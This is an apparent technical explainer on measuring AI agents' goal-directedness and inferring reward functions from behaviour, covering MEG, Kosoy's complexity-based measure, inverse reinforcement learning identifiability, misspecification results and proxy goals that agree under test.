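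Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that anyone can tell a goal from a slightly more specific version of it. MEG does distinguish the two, but it scores the more specific goal higher whenever the behaviour reliably meets the extra condition, even if the agent meets it only as a side effect of taking the shortest route. Starting the agent nearer to the other goal squares would show which description is right.

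A separate experiment shows that MEG can fall steeply when a policy makes mistakes. When the agent moved at random 10% of the time, MEG was 2.4 for the environment's reward and 26.1 for the fitted function. With 90% random moves, both were below 0.1. The 2.4 is probably so low because a stray step next to the cliff lowers the score sharply, and MEG for a known function depends only on the score. A fitted function can be chosen to suit the moves the agent makes.

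### What the measure depends on

MEG depends heavily on which variables the evaluator chooses. MacDermott and colleagues point out that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would reveal little, because the text is what the model chooses. MEG can be misleadingly low if the evaluator leaves out the variable that the system's goal depends on. It can also change if the evaluator replaces "cheese or no cheese" with finer categories. A low value therefore means only that the chosen variables provide little evidence of a goal.

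It is also hard to distinguish an end from the means to it using MEG. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system affects a target only through certain intermediate variables, it appears at least as goal-directed towards the intermediates as towards the target. Suppose the delivery robot's real aim is a satisfied customer, and satisfaction depends only on what happens to the parcel. We can define a second utility function that gives each delivery outcome the expected utility of the resulting satisfaction. Every policy then has the same expected utility under both functions, so they predict the robot's behaviour equally well.

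MEG also describes behaviour only in the situations where someone measured it. Two almost identical policies can get very different values if they differ only in their first move, because that move may take them to different parts of the environment. To tell apart a robot that works out what to do and one that runs a fixed script, you would have to change the street and see which robot adapts. MacDermott and colleagues suggest extending MEG to such interventions, but leave this to future work. Even the existing version requires being able to run other policies in the environment, and they expect it may be impractical to compute for large problems.

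### Charging for complicated goals

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, deals with contrived utility functions by counting their complexity. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, give a version of the definition. In outline, a policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there is a utility function U and a prior ζ (the probabilities of the environments the agent might be in) such that every policy π′ that scores at least as well as π satisfies

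C(π′) ≥ C(U) + C(ζ) + g.

Here C is the complexity in bits, which in its simplest form is the length of the shortest program that performs the task. In *The Learning Theoretic Agenda Status 2023*, Kosoy treats a measure based on length alone as a toy model and prefers one that also accounts for how much computation the program uses. If only length mattered, a short program that tries every possible line of play would count as a simple chess player, even if it needed longer than the age of the universe to choose a move.

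Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the rules and aim of chess take 10,000 bits to specify, and every program that plays as well as a certain champion has a complexity of at least 1,000,000 bits. The champion then has a goal-directed intelligence of at least 990,000 bits. The definition covers every policy that does as well, not just the champion's own program, because otherwise adding useless code to a program would raise its measured intelligence.

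A utility function that simply rewards the champion's own moves has to contain the champion's program, so it is about as complex as the policy and g is close to zero. A short piece of extra code can turn any policy into a utility function of this kind, but that doesn't give every policy a high g. A high g requires a function much simpler than the policies that do well on it, and the twitching creature has none.

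The delivery robots don't have one either, because "Always leave the parcel at the door" is a very short program, and writing down the utilities of three outcomes takes at least as much space. So neither robot counts as intelligent under Kosoy's measure, and the measure provides no reason to prefer U or U′ as an explanation of their behaviour.

For a fixed goal and prior, the measure is essentially Yudkowsky's optimisation power applied to policies, with simpler policies more probable by default. It therefore has the same weakness when policies nearly tie. Suppose a simple chess program scores 0.001 less than the champion under U. If a small change to U puts the simple program 0.001 ahead, it joins the policies that do at least as well as the champion, and the champion's intelligence with respect to the new function drops sharply. The champion's overall intelligence does not drop, because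 the definition can still use the original U.

### Do intelligent agents have nearly unique goals?

Kosoy conjectured that a sufficiently intelligent policy has a well-defined goal. More exactly, the conjecture is that for any pair (U, ζ) and any small loss ε, there is a level g for which the following holds. If a policy has intelligence of at least g with respect to both (U, ζ) and another pair (Ũ, ζ̃), then a policy that is optimal for the second pair loses at most ε under the first. If the conjecture holds, an observer who attributed the wrong goal to a very intelligent agent would do little harm by optimising it. Kosoy was opposing Stuart Armstrong's argument, developed with Sören Mindermann, that behaviour alone cannot reveal preferences.

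Part of the idea is easy to prove, namely that high enough intelligence with respect to a fixed goal and prior guarantees a small regret. Some policy of finite complexity scores within ε of the best possible under U. A policy whose intelligence g exceeds that complexity must beat it, because otherwise the simpler policy would keep g from being that high.

But even zero regret does not make the goal nearly unique. Suppose an agent's first move commits it to one of two equally hard problems. U rewards progress only on the first problem, while Ũ rewards progress on either. An agent that does as well as possible on the first problem is optimal for both functions. If no simple policy can match it on either problem, it is also highly intelligent with respect to both. A policy that does as well as possible on the second problem is also optimal for Ũ but scores nothing under U, so this tie in Ũ is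 a counterexample to the conjecture as stated.

Kosoy also came to think that the formal statement was probably false, but hoped that some other version would hold. In response to a related conjecture in *The Learning Theoretic Agenda Status 2023*, a reader asked whether one could change the utility function slightly, far from anything the optimal policy does, and leave the policy optimal. Kosoy replied that the conjecture was "obviously false" as stated. A counterexample is a second utility function that agrees with the first except after some action the policy never takes, where it is always zero.

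This second counterexample is a less serious problem than the tie. If utilities are never negative, setting some to zero cannot make the avoided action more attractive. An agent that optimises the altered function will score at least as well under the original as the observed policy did. Mistaking the altered function for the original is therefore harmless if the observed policy was close to optimal.

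A critic objected that Kosoy's original conjecture would not allow anyone to infer U, since different utility functions can have the same optimal policy. Kosoy replied that the aim is to do well under the unknown U, which need not involve identifying it. If the observed agent is already optimal, one can just copy it. The interesting case is an agent that does the best it can with limited computing power. A system with more computing power might then serve the same goal better than the agent does, and a theorem of this kind would show when that is safe.

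### Counting the reward functions a policy suits

Xu and Rivera ask how often a policy would turn up if someone chose a reward function at random and then optimised it. They compare this with how often it would turn up if someone simply chose a policy at random:

G(π) = P(π | random reward function) / P(π | random policy).

Every policy may be optimal for some contrived reward function, but only some policies are optimal for many.

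For example, suppose a robot starts at a fork. The left road leads to one parking place, the right road leads to a junction with two more, and the robot stays wherever it parks. A policy specifies a turn at the fork and a turn at the junction, so there are four policies. If each place has a random reward and the longer drive makes no difference, each place is the best one a third of the time. Each of the two policies that go right is therefore optimal for a third of the reward functions. The two that go left differ only in a turn they never make, so they share the remaining third, a sixth each. Choosing policies at random gives each of the four a quarter, so G is 4/3 for going right and 2/3 for going left. G is higher for going right because that road leads to more parking places.

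Averaging over all utility functions prevents a near tie in any one of them from making the result jump. Xu and Rivera mention such jumps as a reason G is hard to compute directly. But the average doesn't depend on any particular goal, so it can't favour U over U′, and it wasn't designed to. For the one-step delivery robot, each of the three actions is best for a third of random utility functions, so G is 1 whichever action the robot always takes.

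To favour simple goals, Xu and Rivera also use sparse reward functions, which reward only a few states or transitions. The idea is that a long list of rewards can explain almost any behaviour. They estimate G by training a classifier on equal numbers of policies from two sources. If the classifier gives a policy probability p of coming from the more goal-directed source, then G = p/(1 − p), so G is 4 when p is 0.8.

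The first test used 10,000 small random environments with ten states, four actions and the option of staying put in every state. The most informative feature was whether the policy stayed where it was. Optimal policies did this less than random ones and passed through states with more exits, which fits the parking example. However, the classifiers could not reliably distinguish policies optimised for sparse rewards from those optimised for rewards everywhere, the comparison meant to exclude contrived goals. When the transitions were less structured, the optimal policies for random rewards were spread almost as evenly as random policies.

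In Taxi, a simple game about picking up and delivering a passenger, the classifier may have learned a clue to goal-directedness instead of goal-directedness itself. Xu and Rivera took trained policies and, at about half of the states where the taxi stayed still, replaced the action with one that moved it. They made these changes without regard to the rewards, so the policies should have become less goal-directed, if anything. Xu and Rivera were surprised that the classifier rated the altered policies as more goal-directed than the originals, and they call the tests of generalisation inconclusive.

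They also fine-tuned the language model Llama-2-7B on mathematics problems. Some versions learned from every token of each answer and others from only one. A classifier distinguished the two kinds using the models' internal activity, and it also worked on models trained with a different set of problems. It placed models trained on ten tokens between the other two kinds, as expected. This is good evidence that the training method leaves a recognisable trace, but weak evidence about goals, because learning from a single token of an answer is only loosely like pursuing a reward in a few states of the world.

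Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that such classifiers can find goals. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, but their classifiers did no better than chance at predicting the task from a network's raw weights. They argue that networks can achieve the same goal in too many ways for the goal to have a recognisable form inside them. But the experiment used only raw weights and two simple tasks, and a classifier can miss information that the weights contain. Xu and Rivera had more success with a network's activity, though they were trying to identify a training method rather than a goal.

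### Checking a language model's moves against its own map

All these measures compare an agent's behaviour with what would be best in the actual environment, so an agent that is mistaken about its environment can look as if it has a different goal, or none. Rajcic and Søgaard describe one remedy, by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which first tests what an agent can do and then measures how fully it uses those abilities for a task. Arghal and colleagues try to find out what the agent believes.

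The experiments tested GPT-OSS-20B, the language model whose preference for useless keys was described earlier. The model received each grid as text. The grids came in five sizes and six wall densities, with ten grids for each combination and ten runs on each grid, for a total of 3,000 runs. The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% with no inner walls to 66.6% in the densest mazes.

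Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This is evidence against some rival explanations of the model's behaviour, such as a preference for moving in a particular direction. When reaching the goal required the intermediate step of fetching a key to open a locked door, the model succeeded in every run. In grids with two equally short routes, it tended to choose the one with a key. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key present and 75.5% without it. With about 100 runs of each kind, a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

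Arghal and colleagues decoded the coarse maps from the model's internal activity just before it started to reason. Their best classifier, a small neural network, labelled about 70% of squares correctly. On one grid size it reached 75.7%, compared with only 39.1% for a simpler linear classifier. The decoded maps were vague about walls, but they placed the agent and the goal less than two squares from their true positions on average, even on the largest grids.

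The researchers used these maps to check whether the model's wrong moves were optimal given its own picture of the grid. On average, 57.9% of the wrong moves were optimal on the decoded map, ranging from 37.4% in the densest mazes to 88.4% in grids with few walls. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

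That figure needs a baseline, because two of the four possible moves in an open grid often lead towards the goal, so some mistakes would look optimal by chance even on a map with the goal in the wrong place. Across all moves, the true grid predicted behaviour better, with 86.9% of moves optimal on it and 82.5% on the decoded map. The researchers think this is because they reduced a blurred picture to one position for the agent and one for the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, more moves were optimal on the decoded maps than on the true grid, but allowing more candidates also makes it easier for any move to count as optimal.

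After the model reasoned, classifiers decoded the map less accurately, falling from about 75% to 60%, but predicted the model's next move more accurately, rising from 41.5% to 66.5%. Before reasoning, another classifier predicted the next five moves exactly in 7.3% of cases. That is low, but random guessing would succeed only 0.1% of the time, so the model seems to have at least a rough plan several moves ahead.

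This evidence helps to separate a mistaken belief from an unusual goal. If a model moves away from the goal square and its decoded map puts the goal in that direction, there is less reason to think that it is pursuing a different goal. The evidence would be stronger if we knew that the decoded map guided the moves. Arghal and colleagues tested this by replacing some of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. The model's choice of move changed only when they replaced activity in every layer at once, either at the text of the grid or just before the answer. Changing a single layer at the kind of position where the classifiers had found the map had no effect, so the map decoded there may not be the one the model uses.

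## What behaviour can and cannot reveal about the goal

A score reduces a policy to one number. An observer who knows what the agent does in every situation has much more information, and can try to infer the reward function from that behaviour. This is called inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced to machine learning in 2000. Economists were already doing something similar, such as by estimating what workers value from the job offers they accept. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that the standard models in the two fields are the same.

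An observer who only wants to copy the agent can use any reward function that reproduces its behaviour. To learn what the agent wants, the observer must find the right reward function, which requires a behavioural model. This is an assumption about how the agent's policy depends on its reward function. The two most common assumptions are that the agent is optimal and that it makes mistakes in a particular way, with worse mistakes being less likely. Even if the observer knows the environment and the agent's whole policy exactly, the reward functions that remain possible are very different under the two assumptions.

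### If the agent is optimal

Optimality tells the observer that in every state the agent's action is at least as good as each alternative. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, write this as a set of inequalities. Suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of features of each step, with weights w. Let μ(s, a) be the expected discounted total of each feature if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy π from then on. Then π is optimal exactly when

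w·(μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0 for every state s and action b.

All the weights that satisfy these inequalities explain the behaviour equally well. They always include w = 0, under which the agent has no preferences and every policy is optimal.

If a delivery robot always leaves the parcel at the door, we can infer that it considers this at least as good as a hand-over and at least as good as losing the parcel. Apart from scale and an added constant, preferences over these three outcomes correspond to directions around a circle, and the two inequalities leave a third of that circle. At one end of this arc, a hand-over is as good as the door, and at the other, losing the parcel is. U′ lies close to the first end, so it is 0.86 away from the function at the other end, on a scale where 1 means opposite preferences. U is only 0.022 from U′ but falls just outside the arc. The robot's behaviour therefore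 rules out a function very similar to U′ but is consistent with some very different ones.

### If the agent makes graded mistakes

Under softmax choice, the agent takes better actions more often, with probabilities proportional to exp(Q/α), as in the entropy-regularised policies described earlier. Its mistakes are then informative, because for a single choice

U(a) − U(b) = α·ln(π(a)/π(b)).

With α = 0.1, a robot that pursues U hands over 59.9% of parcels and leaves 40.1% at the door. The logarithm of that ratio is 0.40, and multiplying it by α gives a utility difference of 0.04. A robot that pursues U′ hands over 47.5%, which gives a difference of −0.01. An observer can tell these robots apart from a few hundred delivery records, and can also infer how strong the preference is, which is impossible from the records of a flawless robot. An observer who doesn't know α can still tell the sign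 of the difference, but to find its size relative to the whole range, they need to know how often the robot fails to deliver, which under U is about once in 37,000 trips.

When the agent acts over many steps, the observer can recover the reward function only up to potential shaping. In the version of the theorem that Kang gives, the transition probabilities and the discount rate are fixed, and α is 1. Two reward functions then produce the same softmax policy if and only if some function Φ of the state satisfies

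R₁(s, a) − R₂(s, a) = Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)].

Kang proves that shaping leaves the policy alone, and credits the converse to Magnac and Thesmar (2002) and Cao and colleagues (2021). Both directions are short:

1. Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s, including the bonus for later randomness, and let V(s) = ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)). Softmax choice means that ln π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s).
2. If two reward functions give the same policy, then Q₁ − V₁ = Q₂ − V₂, so Q₁ − Q₂ = V₁ − V₂. The right-hand side depends only on the state. Call it Φ(s).
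3. The reward is R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)]. Subtracting one reward function from the other gives the formula.
4. Conversely, a shaping term of this form adds Φ(s) to the value of every action in state s, and softmax probabilities ignore a constant that all actions share.

Shaping doesn't change how policies rank, so a complete softmax policy reveals the full ranking of policies in its environment, while an optimal policy reveals only what ranks highest.

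Economists often remove the remaining ambiguity by fixing the reward of one action in each state. In John Rust's study of when to replace bus engines, the cost of a new engine played this role. Kang calls this a normalisation rather than a restriction because it rules out no preferences, which is true as long as the environment stays the same. But the shaping term contains the environment's transition probabilities. If these change, two reward functions that were equivalent may rank policies differently, and a reward that was fixed arbitrarily can lead to wrong predictions.

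Kang also shows that softmax choice can arise in two ways. The agent may value randomness for its own sake, or always take the best action given a temporary preference that the observer cannot see. If these preferences follow the bell-shaped Gumbel distribution, both produce identical data, so an observer can't tell from the records whether a robot that leaves 40% of parcels at the door is choosing at random or has a reason each time.

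### Small errors in the behavioural model

No simple model describes human choices exactly. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, ask how much damage a slightly wrong model does. Let f(R) be the policy that the observer's model predicts for reward function R, and g(R) the policy that the agent would really follow. They call f ε-robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

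- Whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the two reward functions are at most ε apart. The observer who sees g(R₂) and infers R₁ then makes only a small error.
- Whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), they are also at most ε apart, so that the inference would work if the model were right.
- The model f can produce every policy that g can.
- The models f and g are different.

Skalse and Abate measure the distance between reward functions with STARC. In almost every environment, the optimality model fails the second condition when ε is small, because reward functions with the same optimal policy can be far apart. For softmax models, they prove that f is ε-robust to g exactly when the agent behaves as the model predicts for some reward function within ε of its own, so an error in the model is harmless only if it has the same effect on behaviour as a small change in the reward function.

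An error about α passes this test because it only rescales the inferred rewards, but an error about the discount rate fails it. Skalse and Abate explain why with a small environment, adapted here as a delivery round. The robot can drive straight from the depot to the customer, which is worth 0.90, or go through the gate. It discounts at 0.95, but the observer assumes 0.94.

| Reward function | Depot to gate | Gate to customer | Value via the gate at 0.94 | Value via the gate at 0.95 |
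|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Inferred, mild | 0.01 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Inferred, extreme | 94.01 | −99 | 0.95 | −0.04 |

The robot behaves as if the gate route were worth 0.95. Both inferred functions give the route this value at the observer's discount rate, so both fit the behaviour perfectly. At the robot's real rate, the extreme function instead makes the direct route better by 0.94.

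Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for every environment where actions affect what comes next. If the observer is even slightly wrong about the discount rate or the transition probabilities, they cannot guarantee that the inferred reward function is less than 0.5 away from the true one. The theorems cover both optimal and softmax agents. This matters in practice because published estimates of people's discount rates vary widely.

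These are worst cases, as Skalse and Abate acknowledge. A learning method biased towards small rewards would pick the mild function in the table, which ranks the routes correctly. This restriction works if the true function is among the remaining candidates. In their longer paper, Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), who used models of human bias from psychology. Wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved, so a better model can be useful even without a guarantee.

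They also prove that if a model is continuous, as softmax is, even a tiny error in the observed policy can reverse the inferred preferences. Such errors are unavoidable when the observer has only a sample of behaviour. For example, with α = 0.1 again, robots that pursue 0.001U and −0.001U hand over 33.4% and 33.2% of parcels respectively. An observer could easily mistake either for the other, even though the robots have opposite preferences.

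These robots are almost indifferent, but considering only reward functions above a certain size would not exclude them. Skalse and Abate show that one can make a function large without affecting any choice, which adding 5 to every utility would do here. It works better to restrict the differences between utilities. For a one-step choice with known α, each difference is α times the logarithm of a ratio of frequencies. Small errors in the frequencies then cause small errors in the differences, unless some action's frequency is close to zero. The inferred preferences are therefore reliable if the agent is neither almost indifferent nor almost perfect.

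### Goals and irrationality

Both models take for granted roughly how well the agent pursues its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who has to infer this as well. They represent a person by a reward function R and a "planner" p, which turns reward functions into policies and contains all the person's skill, beliefs and biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R). The argument runs as follows:

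1. Behaviour is compatible with every reward function. For any R and any π, there is a planner that ignores R and always returns π. More observation won't help, because the observer already knows the whole policy.
2. The usual remedy in such cases is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the pair.
3. Some absurd pairs are almost as simple as possible. One combines the planner that always returns π with a reward of zero for everything. Another combines a planner that grabs the largest immediate reward with a function that gives 1 for doing what π does and 0 otherwise. Given π, both take only a few extra lines of code. No compatible pair can be much simpler than π itself, since running the planner on the reward function produces π.
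4. Any pair (p, R) has a mirror image that is about equally simple. Replace R by −R, and replace p by a planner that reverses the sign of its input before doing what p does. The behaviour is the same and the preferences are opposite.
5. The pair that we would recognise as correct is probably more complex than the absurd ones, because it contains a detailed account of the person's biases, which isn't in the policy.

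They conclude that neither behaviour nor simplicity can identify the right pair of planner and reward function. If a machine that tries to help makes no assumptions about the planner, then whatever policy it follows, its regret will be at least half of the worst possible under some reward function.

Steps 3 and 4 require only that a few basic operations be short to write in the chosen programming language. Step 5 is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support by pointing out that biases are hard to measure precisely. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, more so for chocolate than for wine, and a correct planner would have to include the size of each effect. The two also note that people disagree about what is rational, and sometimes change their minds about it. The conclusion holds even without step 5. Even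 if the shortest description of a person's behaviour works by computing plans from goals, the correct pair would be only as simple as the absurd ones, and the mirror image would still be just as simple.

Suppose Alice is playing poker against Bob. She holds four tens, and only one hand that Bob might have would beat her. Bob has raised, and she can either fold or call, which means matching his bet and comparing hands. She may want to win the money, or she may want Bob to win because she hopes to go home with him and thinks winning would put him in a good mood.

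| | Alice thinks Bob has the worse hand | Alice thinks Bob has the better hand |
|---|---|---|
| She wants the money | Call | Fold |
| She wants Bob to win | Fold | Call |

If she calls, an observer can narrow her belief and goal to two combinations, but can't tell which is right. Her earlier play may not help, since someone who wants Bob to enjoy his win might first play hard to seem a worthy opponent. Asking her may not help either, because people have reasons to hide their poker strategies and romantic hopes. Letting her raise as well would distinguish some of the possibilities, but a richer game also allows more beliefs and motives.

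### What an assumption of competence can settle

People infer each other's preferences and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that, to do this, people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observing behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few of them, together with enough data, will let us infer someone's preferences.

One obvious assumption is that agents are fairly good at getting what they want. This rules out the mirror image, −U, because a robot that always delivers would do almost as badly as possible under it. Kosoy's measure of goal-directed intelligence excludes all the absurd pairs in the argument, because it requires that no simple policy match the agent's. If every outcome has a reward of zero, any simple policy does as well as the agent's. If the reward is for doing whatever π does, the goal is as complicated as the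 policy. Under −R, almost any policy would do better. MEG, by contrast, excludes the mirror image only if one adds a minus sign for behaviour worse than chance.

Good performance doesn't show which of several similar goals an agent has, though. If the observer assumes only that the agent's regret is at most ε, then by the 2δ bound the agent could have any utility function within ε/2 of one it maximises perfectly. A robot that always leaves the parcel at the door may be maximising U′, or it may have U as its utility function and settle for the easiest outcome within 0.05 of the best. The more similar two utility functions are, the less irrational an agent with one has to be to act as if it had the other.

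The assumption also doesn't help with Alice, who plays well in all four cases. The observer would need to know what she believes about Bob's hand.

Researchers have also tried to describe particular human failings. Evans and colleagues inferred preferences while allowing for people who overvalue immediate rewards or plan only a few steps ahead. This is more realistic than assuming the agent is optimal, but it can still be slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate's theorem about errors in the observed policy covers any continuous model, but they leave open whether their theorem about discount rates extends to people who overvalue immediate rewards. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner from data, separately from the reward function, and met serious practical difficulties, according to Skalse and Abate. Another proposal treats biases as a sensible use of limited thinking time in the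 environment where humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this assumes people want roughly what evolution selected for, which they don't.

### Watching the agent in several environments

If the agent is optimal, watching it in more environments does help to identify its reward function. Amin and Singh (2016), whose result Armstrong and Mindermann summarise, divide the ambiguity of rewards into two parts. The "representational" part consists of scale and added constants, which don't affect preferences. The "experimental" part is everything else, and an observer can remove it by watching the agent in a class of environments that includes all possible transition probabilities, provided the agent acts optimally and keeps the same reward function in all of them.

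For example, the delivery robot might serve two streets. On Away Street, customers are always out, so every attempted hand-over fails. On Home Street, 98% of customers answer the door, and the robot fails to deliver when nobody answers.

| Action | Away Street, U | Away Street, U′ | Home Street, U | Home Street, U′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt a hand-over | 0 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Leave the parcel at the door | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

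On Away Street, the best action is the same under both functions, so even a lifetime of records would not show which one the robot is pursuing. On Home Street, a robot that is optimal for U attempts a hand-over and one that is optimal for U′ chooses the door, so a single trip is enough to tell them apart. The observer must also know what the robot can do. Someone who believed the customers on Away Street were at home would conclude that the robot prefers the door, and would wrongly reject U. Freedman and colleagues (2020) found that such mistakes about the agent's options can be catastrophic for reward inference.

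Varying the share of customers who answer makes the street one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's gambles. A robot that is optimal for U attempts a hand-over whenever the share is above 96%, so we can infer the utility of the door from the point where it switches. To distinguish similar functions, one has to choose the environments finely. If a third function differs from U only in giving the door 0.95, the two lead to different behaviour only where between 95% and 96% of customers answer. That would be one street in a hundred if the share varied evenly from 0 to 100%.

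Observing an agent in many environments can't replace the assumption that it is optimal, because a policy that covers many environments is still one policy, and step 1 of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to it. The robot that has U and accepts anything within 0.05 of the best leaves parcels at the door on both streets, just as a robot that maximises U′ would. For softmax agents, Cao and colleagues showed that combining environments can reduce the ambiguity that shaping leaves, because a difference between two reward functions goes undetected only if it counts as shaping in every environment.

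### What one environment cannot teach

Larian and colleagues study a teacher who knows the true reward function and wants a learner to infer it. The teacher can demonstrate optimal behaviour, compare pairs of trajectories, correct the learner's attempts or stop them early. They prove that even unlimited feedback of all these kinds in one environment may not rule out reward functions that fail in another.

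The theorem assumes that both environments have the same features and the same true weights w*. Any two trajectories differ in their discounted feature totals, and feedback can reveal something about the weights only through such differences. Let 𝒱₁ be the set of all directions that one can build from the differences available in environment 1, and 𝒱₂ the same for environment 2. If 𝒱₂ contains a direction that is not in 𝒱₁, some weights agree with all possible feedback from environment 1 but contradict feedback from environment 2. The proof constructs them:

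1. Take a direction that is in 𝒱₂ but not in 𝒱₁, and remove the part of it that lies in 𝒱₁. What is left, u, is at right angles to every difference in environment 1.
2. Adding any multiple of u to w* therefore changes no comparison in environment 1.
3. Some comparison in environment 2 does depend on u. Add enough of u, with the right sign, and that comparison reverses.

Lowering u, the utility of a hand-over, from 1.00 to 0.97 changes nothing on Away Street, because a robot there can only affect whether the result is the door or a failure. On Home Street, the same change makes the door the better choice, because the two actions there are almost tied under U. In general, the change in u has to exceed the margin of the comparison divided by how strongly the comparison depends on u. The rival reward function is therefore close to the true one only if the other environment contains a near tie.

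Larian and colleagues illustrate the problem with two small grids of white and grey squares. Each colour has the same reward in both grids, but the layouts differ. Optimal demonstrations in the first grid are consistent with a strictly wider range of rewards than those in the second. A learner taught only in the first grid may therefore fail in the second, while one taught in the second, more informative grid does well in both. The paper reports that layout also affected how ambiguous the reward was across 200 random grids.

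The kind of feedback also affects how much can be learned about the reward. With five pieces of feedback in one grid, demonstrations narrowed the possible rewards the most, because each shows that the chosen actions beat all their alternatives. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed them more than demonstrations did, because comparisons also rank the inferior trajectories against each other, while demonstrations show only that the best trajectory beats the rest. Softmax mistakes are more informative than optimal behaviour because they also reveal how the inferior options rank.

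To test the idea, Larian and colleagues wrote an algorithm that picks the environments with the most new information and then picks feedback within them. They tried it on two families of 50 small environments, keeping ten of each for testing. The learned rewards led to zero regret on the unseen environments in one family and nearly zero in the other, while the same amount of randomly chosen feedback led to more regret. The algorithm needed between 4 and 12 environments on average, depending on the family and the kind of feedback. But it relies on a teacher who already knows the reward function, and an observer trying to discover an agent's goal doesn't know which environments will be informative.

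### Which actions past behaviour rules out

An observer who can't identify an agent's goal may still be able to predict that the agent won't take certain actions in a new environment. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out when such predictions are possible, though they assume that the observer knows the goal. In their setup, the agent maximises the expected value of a utility between 0 and 1, and the observer has records of that utility. The observer doesn't know the agent's model of the world, but the agent correctly predicts the effects of each action in the old environment. The records also show what followed from every action.

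Now someone changes the environment by fixing one variable. In the paper's example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and patients start to take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a level that only 40% of past patients had. Among those 40%, treatment 1 always worked and treatment 0 worked half the time. The other 60% may react differently when the drug brings them to that level, so treatment 1 may not be better overall. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that both fit all the past data. In one, treatment 1 works for 80% of patients on the new drug and treatment 0 for 20%. In the other, the rates are 40% and 80%. The observer can't know which of these models the AI has, so can't predict its choice.

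The general condition compares a worst case with a best case. Let p be the share of past cases in which the variable already had its new value, and let s₁ and s₀ be the average utilities of two actions in those cases. If the agent knows nothing else about the case, the observer can rule out action 0 in favour of action 1 exactly when

p·s₁ > p·s₀ + (1 − p).

The left-hand side is calculated as if action 1 were worthless in all the other cases, and the right-hand side as if action 0 were perfect in them. For the medical AI, the condition would require 0.4 > 0.8, which is false. With the same success rates, the observer could rule out treatment 0 if more than two thirds of past patients had the relevant blood pressure. With a utility gap of only 0.04, like the one between a hand-over and the door under U, p would have to exceed 96%. When two actions have nearly equal utility, it is hard to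 predict which one the agent will choose, even if the observer knows the utility function.

Records from several environments tighten these limits. If the observer and the agent know only that something about the variable has changed, but not what, no action can be ruled out. If the agent may overlook small differences in utility, the gap between the two sides must be correspondingly larger.

Bellot and colleagues also consider an agent that has learned to pursue a proxy instead of the recorded utility. In their example, when the recorded utility is 1, the proxy is also 1 with a probability of at least 90%. The limits they derive are looser than before but still exclude some extreme differences between the treatments. However, limits of this form can never rule out an action. The assumption does not restrict how often the proxy is 1 when the recorded utility is 0, so the proxy could always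 be 1 after that action.

A limit on the largest gap works better. If the proxy also lies between 0 and 1 and is within δ of the recorded utility on every outcome, each side of the inequality can change by at most δ. The observer can then still rule out an action when the left-hand side exceeds the right by more than 2δ. If a robot pursues a utility within 0.03 of U, the required margin could be as much as 0.06. Handing over a parcel scores only 0.04 more than leaving it at the door, so the observer can't rule out leaving it at the door, even in a completely familiar environment.

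## Goals that agree under test and differ elsewhere

U and U′ differ by a few hundredths on every trip the delivery robot makes. Two utility functions can also agree exactly on every trip in a test but rank outcomes in opposite orders on trips the test leaves out.

Suppose U rewards getting the parcel to the customer, wherever they now live, and a new function, Z, rewards getting it to the address on the label. Most customers live at that address, and for deliveries to them Z equals U. If a customer has moved, U gives 1 to a delivery at the new home and 0 to one at the old home, while Z does the reverse. Whether Z counts as close to U depends on how many customers have moved.

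### A distance weighted by the test distribution

Let T(x) be the share of test trips on which situation x occurs. The score of a policy in the test is

J_U(π) = Σ T(x)·[Σ P_π(o|x)·U(x, o)],

where the inner sum covers the outcomes o that can follow in situation x. For any other function V, the distance weighted by the test distribution is

d_T(U, V) = Σ T(x)·max |U(x, o) − V(x, o)|,

with the maximum over the outcomes that some policy could bring about in x. In other words, it is the largest gap in each situation, averaged over the test. (For an agent that takes many steps, x is the starting set-up and o is the whole run that follows.)

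The earlier proof of the 2δ bound still works with d_T in place of δ, so a policy's scores under the two functions differ by at most d_T and the regret is at most 2d_T. A situation that never occurs in the test has zero weight, so the functions can differ there by any amount without changing any policy's score. If d_T is zero, every policy has the same score under both functions.

The table compares Z with U′, which, like U, counts only the customer's present home.

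| Customers who have moved | Distance from U to U′ | Regret under U of a robot optimal for U′ | Distance from U to Z | Regret under U of a robot optimal for Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 50% | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

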